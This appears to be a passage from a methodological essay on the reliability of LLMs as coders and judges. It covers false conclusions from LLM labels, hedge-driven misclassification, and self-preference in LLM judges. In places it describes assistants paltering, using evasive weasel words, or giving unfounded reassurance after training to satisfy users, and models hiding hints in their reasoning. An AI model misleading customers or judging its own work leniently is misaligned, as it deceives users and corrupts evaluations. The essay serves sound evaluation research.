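Researchers usually care less about individual labels than about the conclusions they draw from them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested those conclusions on 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. The tasks included judging ideology, stance, framing and misinformation in material such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos. Eighteen models, from small ones with a billion parameters to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels. Each task had five to seven prompts, and about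 a third of the 199 prompts were paraphrases that the team generated.

They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. About half of the comparisons used existing information such as an author's gender, and the others split the texts by whether they contained a keyword. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one regression on the reference labels and another on the LLM coder's labels. They counted the coder's conclusion as wrong in three situations:

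- **False positive:** the coder's labels showed a significant difference (p < 0.05) and the reference labels did not.
- **Missed difference:** the reference labels showed a significant difference and the coder's labels did not.
- **Reversed difference:** both showed a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the reference labels:

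overall risk = (false positive rate + missed rate + reversed rate) / 2

| Coder | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, but it still led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. It reversed only 4.3% of the significant differences. A change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 also counts as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier.

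The false positives are especially worrying for comparisons between AI models. If a coder's error rates were the same for both groups and the true rates were equal, only about 5% of comparisons would show a significant difference. A rate of 26% therefore suggests that error rates often differed between the groups. In a large collection, even a small difference in error rates can produce a false positive. With 5,000 texts in each group and a tactic marked in about 20% of them, a gap of 1.6 percentage points is significant. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but the table shows almost the same false positive rate for the Llama models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

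Labels that agreed closely with the reference labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, a coder with an F1 score of 0.93 had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40.5% on average, and only 2.7% of the estimates were within 10% of the reference value.

Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. However, they had removed disputed texts, so most tasks with a known alpha had perfect agreement (an alpha of 1), and there was little variation to relate to the risk. That may be why the result seems to conflict with the finding that changing the prompt changes more labels on texts that people disagree about.

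### How a small average effect allows a chosen result

In a further analysis of what predicts a wrong conclusion, prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance, compared with 20.8% for the task and 7.7% for the F1 score. Yet for 94.4% of hypotheses with no significant difference in the reference labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. For 98.1% of the significant differences, at least one combination missed the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it.

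These results are compatible because prompts with the same average error rate can be wrong about different hypotheses. Suppose two prompts each give the wrong conclusion for 30 out of 100 hypotheses, with no overlap between the two sets. Prompt choice would then explain none of the variance, because both prompts are wrong equally often. But a researcher who chose a prompt after seeing the results could get a wrong conclusion for any of 60 hypotheses.

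The figure of less than 1% covers only two features of prompts: whether they included worked examples (0.1%) and whether they were detailed or brief (0.01%). It does not measure the effect of paraphrasing. The analysis also controls for the F1 score, so if a better prompt improves conclusions by making the labels more accurate, the analysis attributes that improvement to the F1 score instead of the prompt. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance.

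The 94.4% figure also reflects the choice of model. Researchers could choose among 18 models and five to seven prompts, which gives at least 90 attempts per hypothesis, but some of those models are too weak for a careful researcher to use. With only the seven best models, researchers could find a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses. That still leaves them a lot of freedom, because a reviewer would probably accept any of those seven.

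The seven models had an average false positive rate of about 27%. If each combination of model and prompt made its errors independently, the researchers would need only four attempts to find a false positive for 72% of the hypotheses. They had at least 35 attempts and found one for 69.7%, so many combinations must have made the same mistakes. Agreement among several models or prompts is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among the same number of independent coders.

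### Using human labels to reduce the risk

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions, with samples of 25 to 1,000 texts. The approaches differed in three respects:

- **Which texts people label:** a random sample, the texts on which the model reports least confidence, or texts on which another algorithm predicts errors.
- **How the analysis uses their labels:** alone, mixed with the model's labels, or in a statistical correction.
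- **Which model labels the other texts:** a random one, GPT-4o, or the one that performs best on the human sample.

Mixing human and model labels without correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. One correction, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to about the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrections raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing.

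Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, but this is limited evidence that the method works well, because a small sample seldom shows a significant difference of any kind. Random labels had a false positive rate of only 8%, but they missed 93% of the real differences.

With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any approach that used an LLM coder. This is somewhat surprising, because the corrections use the same human labels and add information from the model. The model's labels may have been too inaccurate on many tasks to help. The test also favoured human labels because it treated them as error-free and because, in the smaller datasets, the human sample could include up to 70% of the texts used to reach the reference conclusion. A researcher with 1,000 human labels and a much larger collection of texts may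 therefore gain more from a correction than these averages suggest.

### When a new coder changes the finding

The largest shifts occur when changing the coder also changes the definition being applied. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 models questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's suggestion. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether the model's written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it acknowledged the hint.

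| Classifier | What it looks for | All 12 models | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Any of 38 patterns that refer to a hint | 74.4% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Text patterns plus three LLM coders | A matching pattern or, failing that, a majority vote | 82.6% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

When different classifiers coded the same reasoning, the faithfulness rate for Qwen3.5-27B differed by up to 30.6 points. Switching from the combined classifier to Claude moved Qwen from first to seventh of the 12 models and OLMo from ninth to third.

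The combined classifier and Claude disagreed most on hints that expressed someone's opinion. The combined classifier counted 97.3% of these cases as acknowledged, and Claude counted 53.9%. Only the combined classifier found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude did in two. In a typical example, a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes that it "also" arrives at B. The text patterns detect the mention of the hint, but Claude treats the model's own analysis as the reason for its answer.

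Young considers both readings defensible and attributes the gap to different definitions. There were no human labels to show which classifier came closer to either definition. The 30.6-point gap is therefore mainly a warning about comparing studies that use the same word for different things, and it does not show how far apart two models would be if they applied one codebook. (The text-pattern rates for individual types of hint also imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%, so the comparison between the other two classifiers is safer.)

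Changing the coding model can change the results for reasons unrelated to judgement. In *Fine-grained and Dense Annotation of Czech Propaganda Using Large Language Models*, Sabol and Horák (2025) had two models mark manipulative passages in Czech news, and two people checked the marks. For "fabulation", which covers unsupported or invented claims, 92.5% of 40 verdicts on GPT-OSS's marks were favourable, compared with 32% of 50 verdicts on DeepSeek R1's. These samples are small, and the checkers often disagreed with each other. DeepSeek's lower score was partly due to formatting, because it sometimes added spaces or explanations to the text it returned. Similar formatting could cause a script that extracts labels from a model's replies to miss some of them, which would look like a lower prevalence.

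A finding can also keep its direction under a new coder but lose statistical significance. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about misinformation makes language models less likely to help someone act on a false notice. In an early experiment, human graders judged that two models acted on the false claim in 32 of 40 replies without the warning and in 21 of 40 with it (odds ratio 3.97, p = 0.008).

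Kanaan and colleagues report that the direction and approximate size of this effect held under every grading they tried. The p-value is less stable. If another grader had counted three more of Gemma 2 27B's replies after the warning as acting on the claim, the odds ratio would still be 2.7, but p would rise to 0.051. The choice of grading scale could also matter, because two graders agreed closely on whether a reply acted on the claim (kappa 0.93) but much less on a three-point scale of how harmful it was (0.54).

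A comparison between conditions can be more accurate than the individual labels used to make it. In a related experiment, Kanaan and colleagues gave the models simulated tools, such as one for sending payments, and used a script to score harmful actions. Three people checked 48 trials, and the script's scores matched theirs on only about two-thirds. But correcting for the script's errors only reduced the difference between two types of warning from 21.0 to 19.5 points. The errors seem to have largely cancelled out between the two conditions, although 48 trials give only a rough estimate of them.

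Young recommends reporting a range of results from several classifiers, and Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and publishing the result from each. Both practices make it harder to select a convenient result, and they reveal findings that depend on one coder. But the range is not a margin of error, because all the coders can err in the same direction. Suppose 5% of answers contain weasel words, and three coders each have a sensitivity of 0.85 but specificities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. They would report 13.75%, 11.85% and 9.95%, all above the true figure.

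## Whether coders respond to wording or to misleading function

Several coders can err in the same direction if they all rely on the same surface markers. A coder may mark an honest statement of uncertainty as weasel words because it contains "might", or miss a misleading omission because the answer is plainly worded.

Suppose a manufacturer has recalled one batch of laptop batteries because they can overheat, and the shop has not checked whether a particular laptop's battery comes from that batch. The assistant's instructions include both facts. A customer asks whether the battery is any good. All four of these answers are literally true.

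| Type of answer | Answer | Weasel words? | Paltering? | Marks from a coder that goes by hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, honest | "It might be part of a recall. Some of these batteries could overheat, and I'm not certain whether yours is one." | No | No | Both |
| Plain, honest | "The manufacturer recalled one batch because it overheats. We have not checked yours." | No | No | Neither |
| Hedged, misleading | "Many customers seem happy with it, and it could last up to ten hours." | Yes | Yes | Both |
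| Plain, misleading | "We fitted it in March, and it ran for ten hours in our test." | No | Yes | Neither |

If the four answers were equally common, this coder would report that 50% contain weasel words, when the true figure is 25%. It would also report that 50% contain paltering, which is correct, but only because its false positive on the honest hedge offsets the omission it misses. Its sensitivity and specificity for paltering are both 0.5, so its labels are no better than chance.

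The coder would do much worse at comparing models. Suppose that out of 100 answers, a cautious model gives 60 hedged honest ones, 20 plain honest ones, 10 hedged misleading ones and 10 plain misleading ones. A blunt model gives 5 hedged honest answers, 55 plain honest ones, 5 hedged misleading ones and 35 plain misleading ones. The blunt model misleads twice as often, in 40% of its answers against 20%, but the coder would report 10% for the blunt model and 70% for the cautious one because it counts every hedged answer as misleading and every plain answer as honest.

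### Codebooks that list suspicious words

A codebook's definition can lead coders to mark honest uncertainty as misleading. The prompt that Liang and colleagues gave their coder describes weasel words as language that seems informative but stays vague or evasive, and singles out qualifiers such as "some", "many", "might" and "could". The hedged honest answer contains three of those four words. A coder that marks it is arguably following the codebook, so comparing its labels with those of people who apply the same codebook may not reveal a problem.

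In two examples from the same study, honest answers contain these words. In the first, the instructions describe a health supplement that "isn't fully tested and may have mild side effects", and the assistant warns the customer that some people may experience mild side effects. The warning needs a qualifier to report the instructions accurately. In the second, a shopper wants a television with HDR, a picture-quality feature, but the product list doesn't specify HDR for any of the three models. One assistant recommends a model but admits it isn't certain about HDR and suggests checking the specifications. After training to satisfy users, the assistant instead calls two of the models "likely to have HDR capability". Both replies contain "might", so the word does not distinguish the admission from the unfounded reassurance.

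Whether the coder responds to wording or to misleading function affects how to interpret the study's finding that weasel words are the dominant tactic in political answers. On political opinion questions, the coder found them in 36% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% from GPT-4o-mini. Liang and colleagues suggest that models strategically use ambiguous language to avoid commitments. Some answers may well do that, but a fair summary of a dispute also tends to include phrases like "some economists argue" and "this could raise prices". The percentages do not show how much of the difference between the models is due to evasion and how much to style.

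A stricter codebook could count a qualifier as a weasel word only if the assistant had something more specific to say, or if the vague wording hid that the claim had no basis. The coder would then need the background facts to code weasel words as well as paltering.

### What trained detectors pick up

The detectors in *When Agents Persuade* clearly illustrate reliance on surface markers, but they are classifiers fine-tuned on labelled news sentences, not prompted language models. A prompted model can in principle apply a definition that conflicts with its learned tendencies, so the results are only suggestive for LLM coders.

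On sentences from the news dataset, the detectors for loaded language and doubt performed similarly, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.76. On articles written by Llama 3.1, the loaded language detector still agreed well with human annotators, but the doubt detector agreed so poorly that it was dropped from the study. The scores are not directly comparable, because the second check compared counts per article, but the doubt detector's good result on the original test set gave little indication that it would do poorly on the Llama articles. It did poorly partly because doubt is hard to identify consistently, as pairs of humans reached kappas of only 0.46 and 0.30 on it.

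An examination of the flagged sentences suggests what the detectors had learned:

- The doubt detector mainly flagged questions.
- The detector for flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) reacted to phrases such as "our state", even in a message of prayer after an earthquake.
- The name-calling detector could flag a reporter's account of fans calling a goalkeeper "useless".
- The loaded language detector flagged a market report in which sugar prices were "languishing".

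The last case shows that emotive vocabulary can mislead a detector even when the tactic consists largely of word choice.

A separate detector, which classified whole articles as propaganda or not, flagged 80 of the 553 articles that Llama wrote when prompted for neutral news. The flagged articles contained an average of 2.6 technique cues, compared with 2.2 in the unflagged ones (p = 0.026). The difference was similar for Mistral Small 3 but not statistically significant (2.6 against 2.09, p = 0.37). These counts came from the sentence detectors, so a higher count may reflect more emotive words rather than more propaganda techniques. Some articles may also have been slanted despite the neutral prompt.

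### Vagueness and detail as signs of deceit

Prompted language models show a similar tendency when used to detect lies. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, had three models label courtroom testimony, people's descriptions of acquaintances, and hotel reviews as truthful or deceptive. The models then explained their labels, and the researchers looked at which cues the explanations mentioned.

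The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 descriptions of an acquaintance and labeled all of them "deceptive", but 11 of the speakers were telling the truth. One had complained that friends stopped seeing someone "just because the, that whole reason", which is ordinary loose speech. The same cue worked well for court statements, where 11 of the 14 that the model called deceptive for vagueness were deceptive.

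Detail had the opposite effect, leading Llama to judge reviews truthful. In a sample of 86 hotel reviews for which Llama's explanation mentioned specificity, it called all 67 that lacked detail deceptive, though 13 were genuine. It accepted the other 19 as truthful because they were detailed, though 7 were fabricated. A coder that relies on wording can accept a vivid fabricated review, and it might accept a plainly worded misleading answer for much the same reason.

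These experiments have clear limits. The models gave their explanations after the labels, so the explanations may be justifications rather than causes, and a model naturally mentions vagueness mostly when it has already answered "deceptive". Miah and colleagues also did not vary the wording of the same statement, and they studied human lies, not answers from AI models. GPT-4o cited vagueness in only two descriptions of acquaintances and was right both times. The results for Llama do show that a cue's value depends on the setting, and a coder that performs well on one kind of text may use the same cue on another kind where the cue fails.

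### Why asking about omissions is not enough

Fox and colleagues tried telling the coder to look for the kind of omissions it had missed in their medical notes. When asked only for a yes or no on whether the transcript supported the note, the coder flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of perfect notes. When it was also asked whether anything important was missing, those rates rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. The added instruction made the coder much more likely to flag notes with or without an omission, but only slightly better at telling the two apart.

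The coder may miss omissions because a missing fact leaves it no passage to examine. AbsenceBench, an earlier benchmark, found the same weakness even when models were given both the original and the shortened document. People may not share this weakness. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, though the task was different.

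Giving a model coder the true facts can lead it to overrate omission. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini was given the true facts and rated another model's replies for omission and fabrication. It sometimes rated omission higher than a human did because a reply left out a known detail, even though the reply contained everything the user's question required. A codebook for paltering therefore has to specify which facts matter to the customer, or short answers will look misleading.

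The clearest evidence on what to tell the coder comes from a study of charts. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gave 16 vision-capable models 2,336 posts about COVID-19, half of them with misleading charts. Depending on the condition, the models were not told whether a chart was misleading, were told that it was, or were told which errors it contained, such as a truncated axis or cherry-picked data. They then rated how much each of five rhetorical techniques contributed to the misleading effect.

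Without a warning, most models called far too many charts misleading. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of all charts. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged 86% of the misleading charts and about 67% of those that were not misleading. The models also explained their verdicts in much the same terms whether or not a chart was misleading, and their explanations were more alike for charts on the same subject than for charts with the same error.

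Many models attributed errors to "information access", the choice of which data to include or leave out, regardless of the type of error. DeepSeek-VL2 assigned it more than half of the total rating for every type. Eleven visualisation experts who knew the errors attributed mainly faulty reasoning, such as cherry-picking, to information access, and attributed faults such as a truncated axis to the visual design. So a model can report missing information without having found a specific omission.

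Blasilli and Angelini measured how much each model's ratings varied between types of error. Telling the models only that a chart was misleading lowered this score slightly, by 0.04 on average. Naming the errors raised it by about 0.35, from a range of roughly 0.25–0.54 to 0.38–1.01, compared with 0.91 for the experts. The score measures variation, not accuracy. A model could also choose "information access" based on the word "cherry-picking" in the prompt, without using the chart. A control with the error names but no chart would show how much of the increase came from the names alone.

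A bare warning can also change how models judge motives. On a second set of 130 charts, all misleading, models gave higher ratings for deliberate deception after being told that the charts were misleading, although the warning contained nothing about who made them. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL gave the highest ratings. This is a reason for a study of chatbots to give the coder the recall notice but no hint that the assistant is deceptive. Liang and colleagues' prompt opens with "You are an AI bullshit evaluator", which could have a similar but milder effect.

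### Experiments that change the style and keep the content

Perturbation experiments can separate wording from function by restyling a text without changing what it conveys. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 GPT-4o-mini answers on matters such as credit scores and hiring decisions. They had the same model write ten versions of each answer, including more emphatic, more hedged, more formal, shorter and longer ones. Six LLM coders then labelled each version on criteria such as whether it explained its decision or contained a warning. The researchers also translated the original answers into five languages.

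For explanations, each of the six coders was less consistent with itself across the rewrites (alpha 0.24 to 0.47) than across the translations (0.63 to 0.97). Changing the style within English therefore affected this label more than changing the language did. Raw agreement also fell, from 82–99% across translations to 64–78% across rewrites, so the label's rarity does not explain the low alphas.

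Some of the changed labels may have been correct. A shortened answer may lose its explanation, and a hedge such as "based on limited information" could reasonably count as a warning. Nobody checked all of the rewrites by hand. The published scores pool the ten styles, so they do not show whether hedging, length or formality caused the changes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting suitable content than its absence. In one case, the model labelled a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though the original also lacked one.

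*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only the spelling and punctuation of responses and had four LLM coders decide which of two options each response supported. A label that changes after such edits is much harder to defend than one that changes after a rewrite, though the researchers did not verify every altered response.

Neither experiment covered weasel words or paltering. Most research on style tests whether it affects scores for quality or correctness. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), models judged answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the answer. Llama 3 8B wrongly rejected 5.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form and 52.2% with the added phrases. For Llama 3 70B, the rate rose only from 5.2% to 8.2%. The phrases did not sway human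 judges.

The hedges also raised the smaller model's rejection rate for wrong answers from 46.8% to 87.2%, because it had become more likely to reject any hedged answer, right or wrong. In a validation sample made up mostly of wrong answers, the hedges would have appeared to improve its judgement. Phrases that expressed confidence had a smaller effect in the same direction, raising the rejection rate for correct answers to 9.9%.

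These results show that wording can sway a verdict even when the coder has been given the right answer. The size of the effect does not transfer to tactic coding, especially because the models tested are old. The kind of error should transfer better to paltering than to weasel words, because a hedge is part of what makes something a weasel word. A hedge has no bearing on whether an answer is correct, and it does not settle whether an answer omits a material fact, which is the concern with paltering.

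It is also hard to change a hedge without changing what the text claims. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of automated peer review, rewrote scientific papers to sound more or less confident and used an automatic score to check that their content was preserved. The score for the less confident versions rose from 0.895 to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedging and boosting expressions before comparing the texts. These expressions therefore accounted for some of the apparent change in content, which makes sense because "the drug may work" claims less than "the drug works".

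Human checks help, but they have to test whether the rewording preserved what it was meant to preserve. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) had people compare 320 research ideas with restyled versions to confirm that the scientific content was the same. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), graduate students compared 500 answers with versions that differed in length or emotional tone and rated, among other things, whether the facts were preserved. A study of paltering would need readers who know about the recall to confirm that both versions leave a customer with the same belief about the battery.

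A direct test would use many sets of four answers like those about the battery and compare how often the coder marks each kind:

wording effect = marking rate for hedged answers − marking rate for plain answers, with equally misleading content

function effect = marking rate for misleading answers − marking rate for honest answers, with equally hedged wording

Suppose a coder marks paltering in 10% of plain honest answers, 50% of hedged honest ones, 50% of plain misleading ones and 90% of hedged misleading ones. Hedging raises the rate by 40 points, and so does misleading function. The coder detects something about the omission, but it responds just as strongly to hedges. For paltering, the effect of hedging should be close to zero. For weasel words, it should be close to zero among honest answers and large among misleading ones.

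### When wording is legitimate evidence

The objection that coders should respond to wording, because rhetoric consists of it, is right for some tactics. Loaded language is largely a matter of word choice, so a coder that ignored emotive words could not find it. A researcher can also use an explicit word list to count hedges as a feature of style, and report that one model hedges twice as often as another. This is misleading only if the researcher calls the count a measure of evasion.

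Wording can also be useful evidence of a tactic even when it does not define the tactic. If most hedged answers in a collection are evasive, a coder that labels hedged answers as evasive will usually be right. But researchers have to establish that link for the texts they are coding, and it can change between the groups they compare. For example, vagueness indicated deception well in Llama's courtroom cases but poorly in its descriptions of acquaintances.

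Liang and colleagues' simulated shop suggests that training can change the link too. Before the assistant was trained to satisfy users, replies labelled as containing weasel words were associated with purchases that served the shopper slightly worse, by 0.15 points with the other tactics held constant. After the training, the label was more common, but there was no significant difference in how well the purchases served the shopper. The rise in the weasel-word percentage is therefore weak evidence that the assistant's vagueness was doing shoppers more harm.

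## Whether models judge text from their own family leniently

An LLM coder that is sensitive to a text's wording may also be sensitive to which model wrote it. Self-preference is a model's undue leniency toward its own outputs, and family preference is undue leniency toward outputs of other models from the same developer. Both could distort a study of which AI models mislead most, because the coder often comes from one of the developers being compared.

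Undue leniency is hard to establish, because a low count of paltering for the coder's own family may reflect either leniency or better behaviour. Quality scores raise the same problem, since a strong model that rates its own answers above all others may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with known correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was for answers that were in fact better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favours its own wrong answer, persisted, particularly on questions the judge had answered badly.

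A raw preference therefore proves nothing. To isolate leniency, researchers have to hold the quality of the answers constant.

### Same answers, different judges

The most direct way to test whether models favor their own family is to have judges from different families assess the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. They measured a judge's support for a family as the share of comparisons that family won, counting half a win for each side when the judge's verdict changed with the order. No judge saw answers it had written, so the study measures family preference only.

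| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift (points) | Naive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

The naive gap, which is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other families, mostly reflects how good each family's answers were. It correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, and it makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look impartial. The lift removes a family's average strength by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. All four lifts were positive and statistically significant, averaging 6.7 points.

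A lift can still arise without favouritism if some judges are better than others at telling good answers from bad. A judge that cannot tell them apart gives every family about 50% support, which helps a weak family. Yi's answers were the weakest and the Yi judge gave them 49.7% support, so an inability to tell good answers from bad could explain most of Yi's lift. It could not explain Gemma's, because the Gemma judge gave Gemma more than 50% support while the other judges gave it less than 50%.

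Awuni and colleagues also had people pick the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. On the 248 matched pairs where two people agreed, adding the human verdict to the analysis left the family effect almost unchanged. However, the models were not very good judges. They reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and they matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time. Order effects of this kind don't arise when a coder marks one text at a time.

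### Adjusting for independent ratings

A second design uses an outside measure of quality, usually human ratings, and asks whether a judge scores its own answers higher than that measure predicts. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, express this as a regression:

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ × reference score + γⱼ × self + λ × family + η + ε

- α is a constant, and δⱼ is how generous judge j is in general.
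- βⱼ is how closely judge j's scores follow the reference score.
- "Self" is 1 if judge j wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is self-preference.
- "Family" is 1 if another model from judge j's family wrote the answer, so λ is family preference. Each family has its own λ.
- η adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness, and ε is random error.

In a simulated example with βⱼ = 0.8 and γⱼ = 0.25, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's, although both have a reference score of 0.5.

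Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied their statistical model to 5,364 answers from nine language models. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, and the nine models also served as judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no such preference. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

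Llama 3 8B had a significantly negative self-preference. Most of this came from scores for faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to the material supplied. People saw little difference between the models in faithfulness, but the Llama judges gave lower scores, especially to their own answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model used as a coder will be biased in favour of its own family.

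The effects were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare the typical self-preference to a difference of 0.02 between two models' scores, on a scale where nearly all average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. A difference of that size could still change a ranking because the models' scores were so close.

Noise in the human ratings could produce an effect of this size. Agreement among the raters was low, with an average alpha of 0.28. This implies a reliability of roughly 0.54 for the average of three ratings, so the regression adjusts for only about half of any real difference in quality. If βⱼ were 0.8 and a judge's answers were truly better than the rest by 0.05, about 0.8 × 0.46 × 0.05 = 0.018 would appear as self-preference. Noise would push the estimates up for strong models and down for weak ones, which is close to the pattern for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Noise explains less well the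 positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older and weaker than GPT-4o. The main results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from judges in an unrelated family.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

Tasks with an answer key avoid noisy ratings, but a model that got a question wrong may be a poor judge of any answer to that question, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge's preference for the substitute cannot be self-preference, so they subtracted it from its preference for its own answer. For open-ended tasks without an answer key, such as translation, they used other language models to decide which answer was worse.

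| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 35.5% | about 35% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the same questions | 65.4% | about 42% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | about 34% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 49.2% | about 67% | −17.8 |

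The percentages are the average probability that the judge assigned to the worse of two answers. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to favour its own answers, but it scored other models' mistakes just as highly. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that such evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4% that may be genuine.

Results varied widely around that average. In 20 of the 54 published tests, the judge preferred the substitute to its own answer, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. These cases offset others in which a large preference remained. The largest remaining preferences were mostly found in the larger judges, and a researcher would probably choose a large model as a coder too. More than a tenth of a particular coder's apparent leniency may therefore be real.

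The subtraction may also remove too much. Roytburg and colleagues drew substitutes from every model whose answer had the same outcome, apparently including models from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, comparing its own mistakes with those of another Qwen model would hide some of that preference.

### Self-recognition and familiarity

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the leniency that remains. One is self-recognition, in which a judge detects that it wrote an answer and scores it higher for that reason. The other is familiarity, in which a judge scores an answer higher because the text is more predictable to it. Perplexity measures this predictability, and is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the successive words or parts of words in a text. Models tend to assign low perplexity to their own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*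 (2024) found that judges favoured low-perplexity answers whether or not they had written them, which suggests that authorship itself may not matter.

The study by Awuni and colleagues suggests that familiarity is part of the explanation. Average perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model, was about 2 for text from the judge's own family and about 4 for text from another. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. As they point out, this doesn't show that predictability causes the preference. The same training might make a style more predictable to a judge and also lead the judge to rate it highly.

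Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all the sets on a seven-point scale. Their choices were recognisable: a simple classifier could tell which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Most judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. That preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets, giving at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. There was also no significant overall preference in an analysis of all ten judges that let the effect differ between them.

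The researchers then told the judges who had supposedly made each set. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another language model's, regardless of who had really made them. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. An authorship label alone can therefore change a judge's scores, though not always in the supposed author's favour.

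In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested both explanations on judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. On programming tasks, when nine open-weight judges correctly identified failed work as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass it as they were to pass failed work from unrelated models. When they did not recognise their own work, the ratio was 0.72. Recognition may not be the cause, because a judge may be more inclined to claim code that looks correct to it. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the most predictable outputs, self-preference remained on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48) but nearly disappeared on medical conversations (1.03).

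Each explanation for leniency calls for a different precaution. If leniency came only from being told who wrote a text, removing model names from the transcript would solve it. If it came from the text's familiarity, removing names would do little. Having an unrelated model paraphrase every answer might help, but it can also remove the weasel words that the coder is supposed to find. A coder may also share a knowledge gap with the model it is judging, as in the earlier finding that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. In that case, the remedy is to supply the missing facts.

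### From scoring to marking tactics

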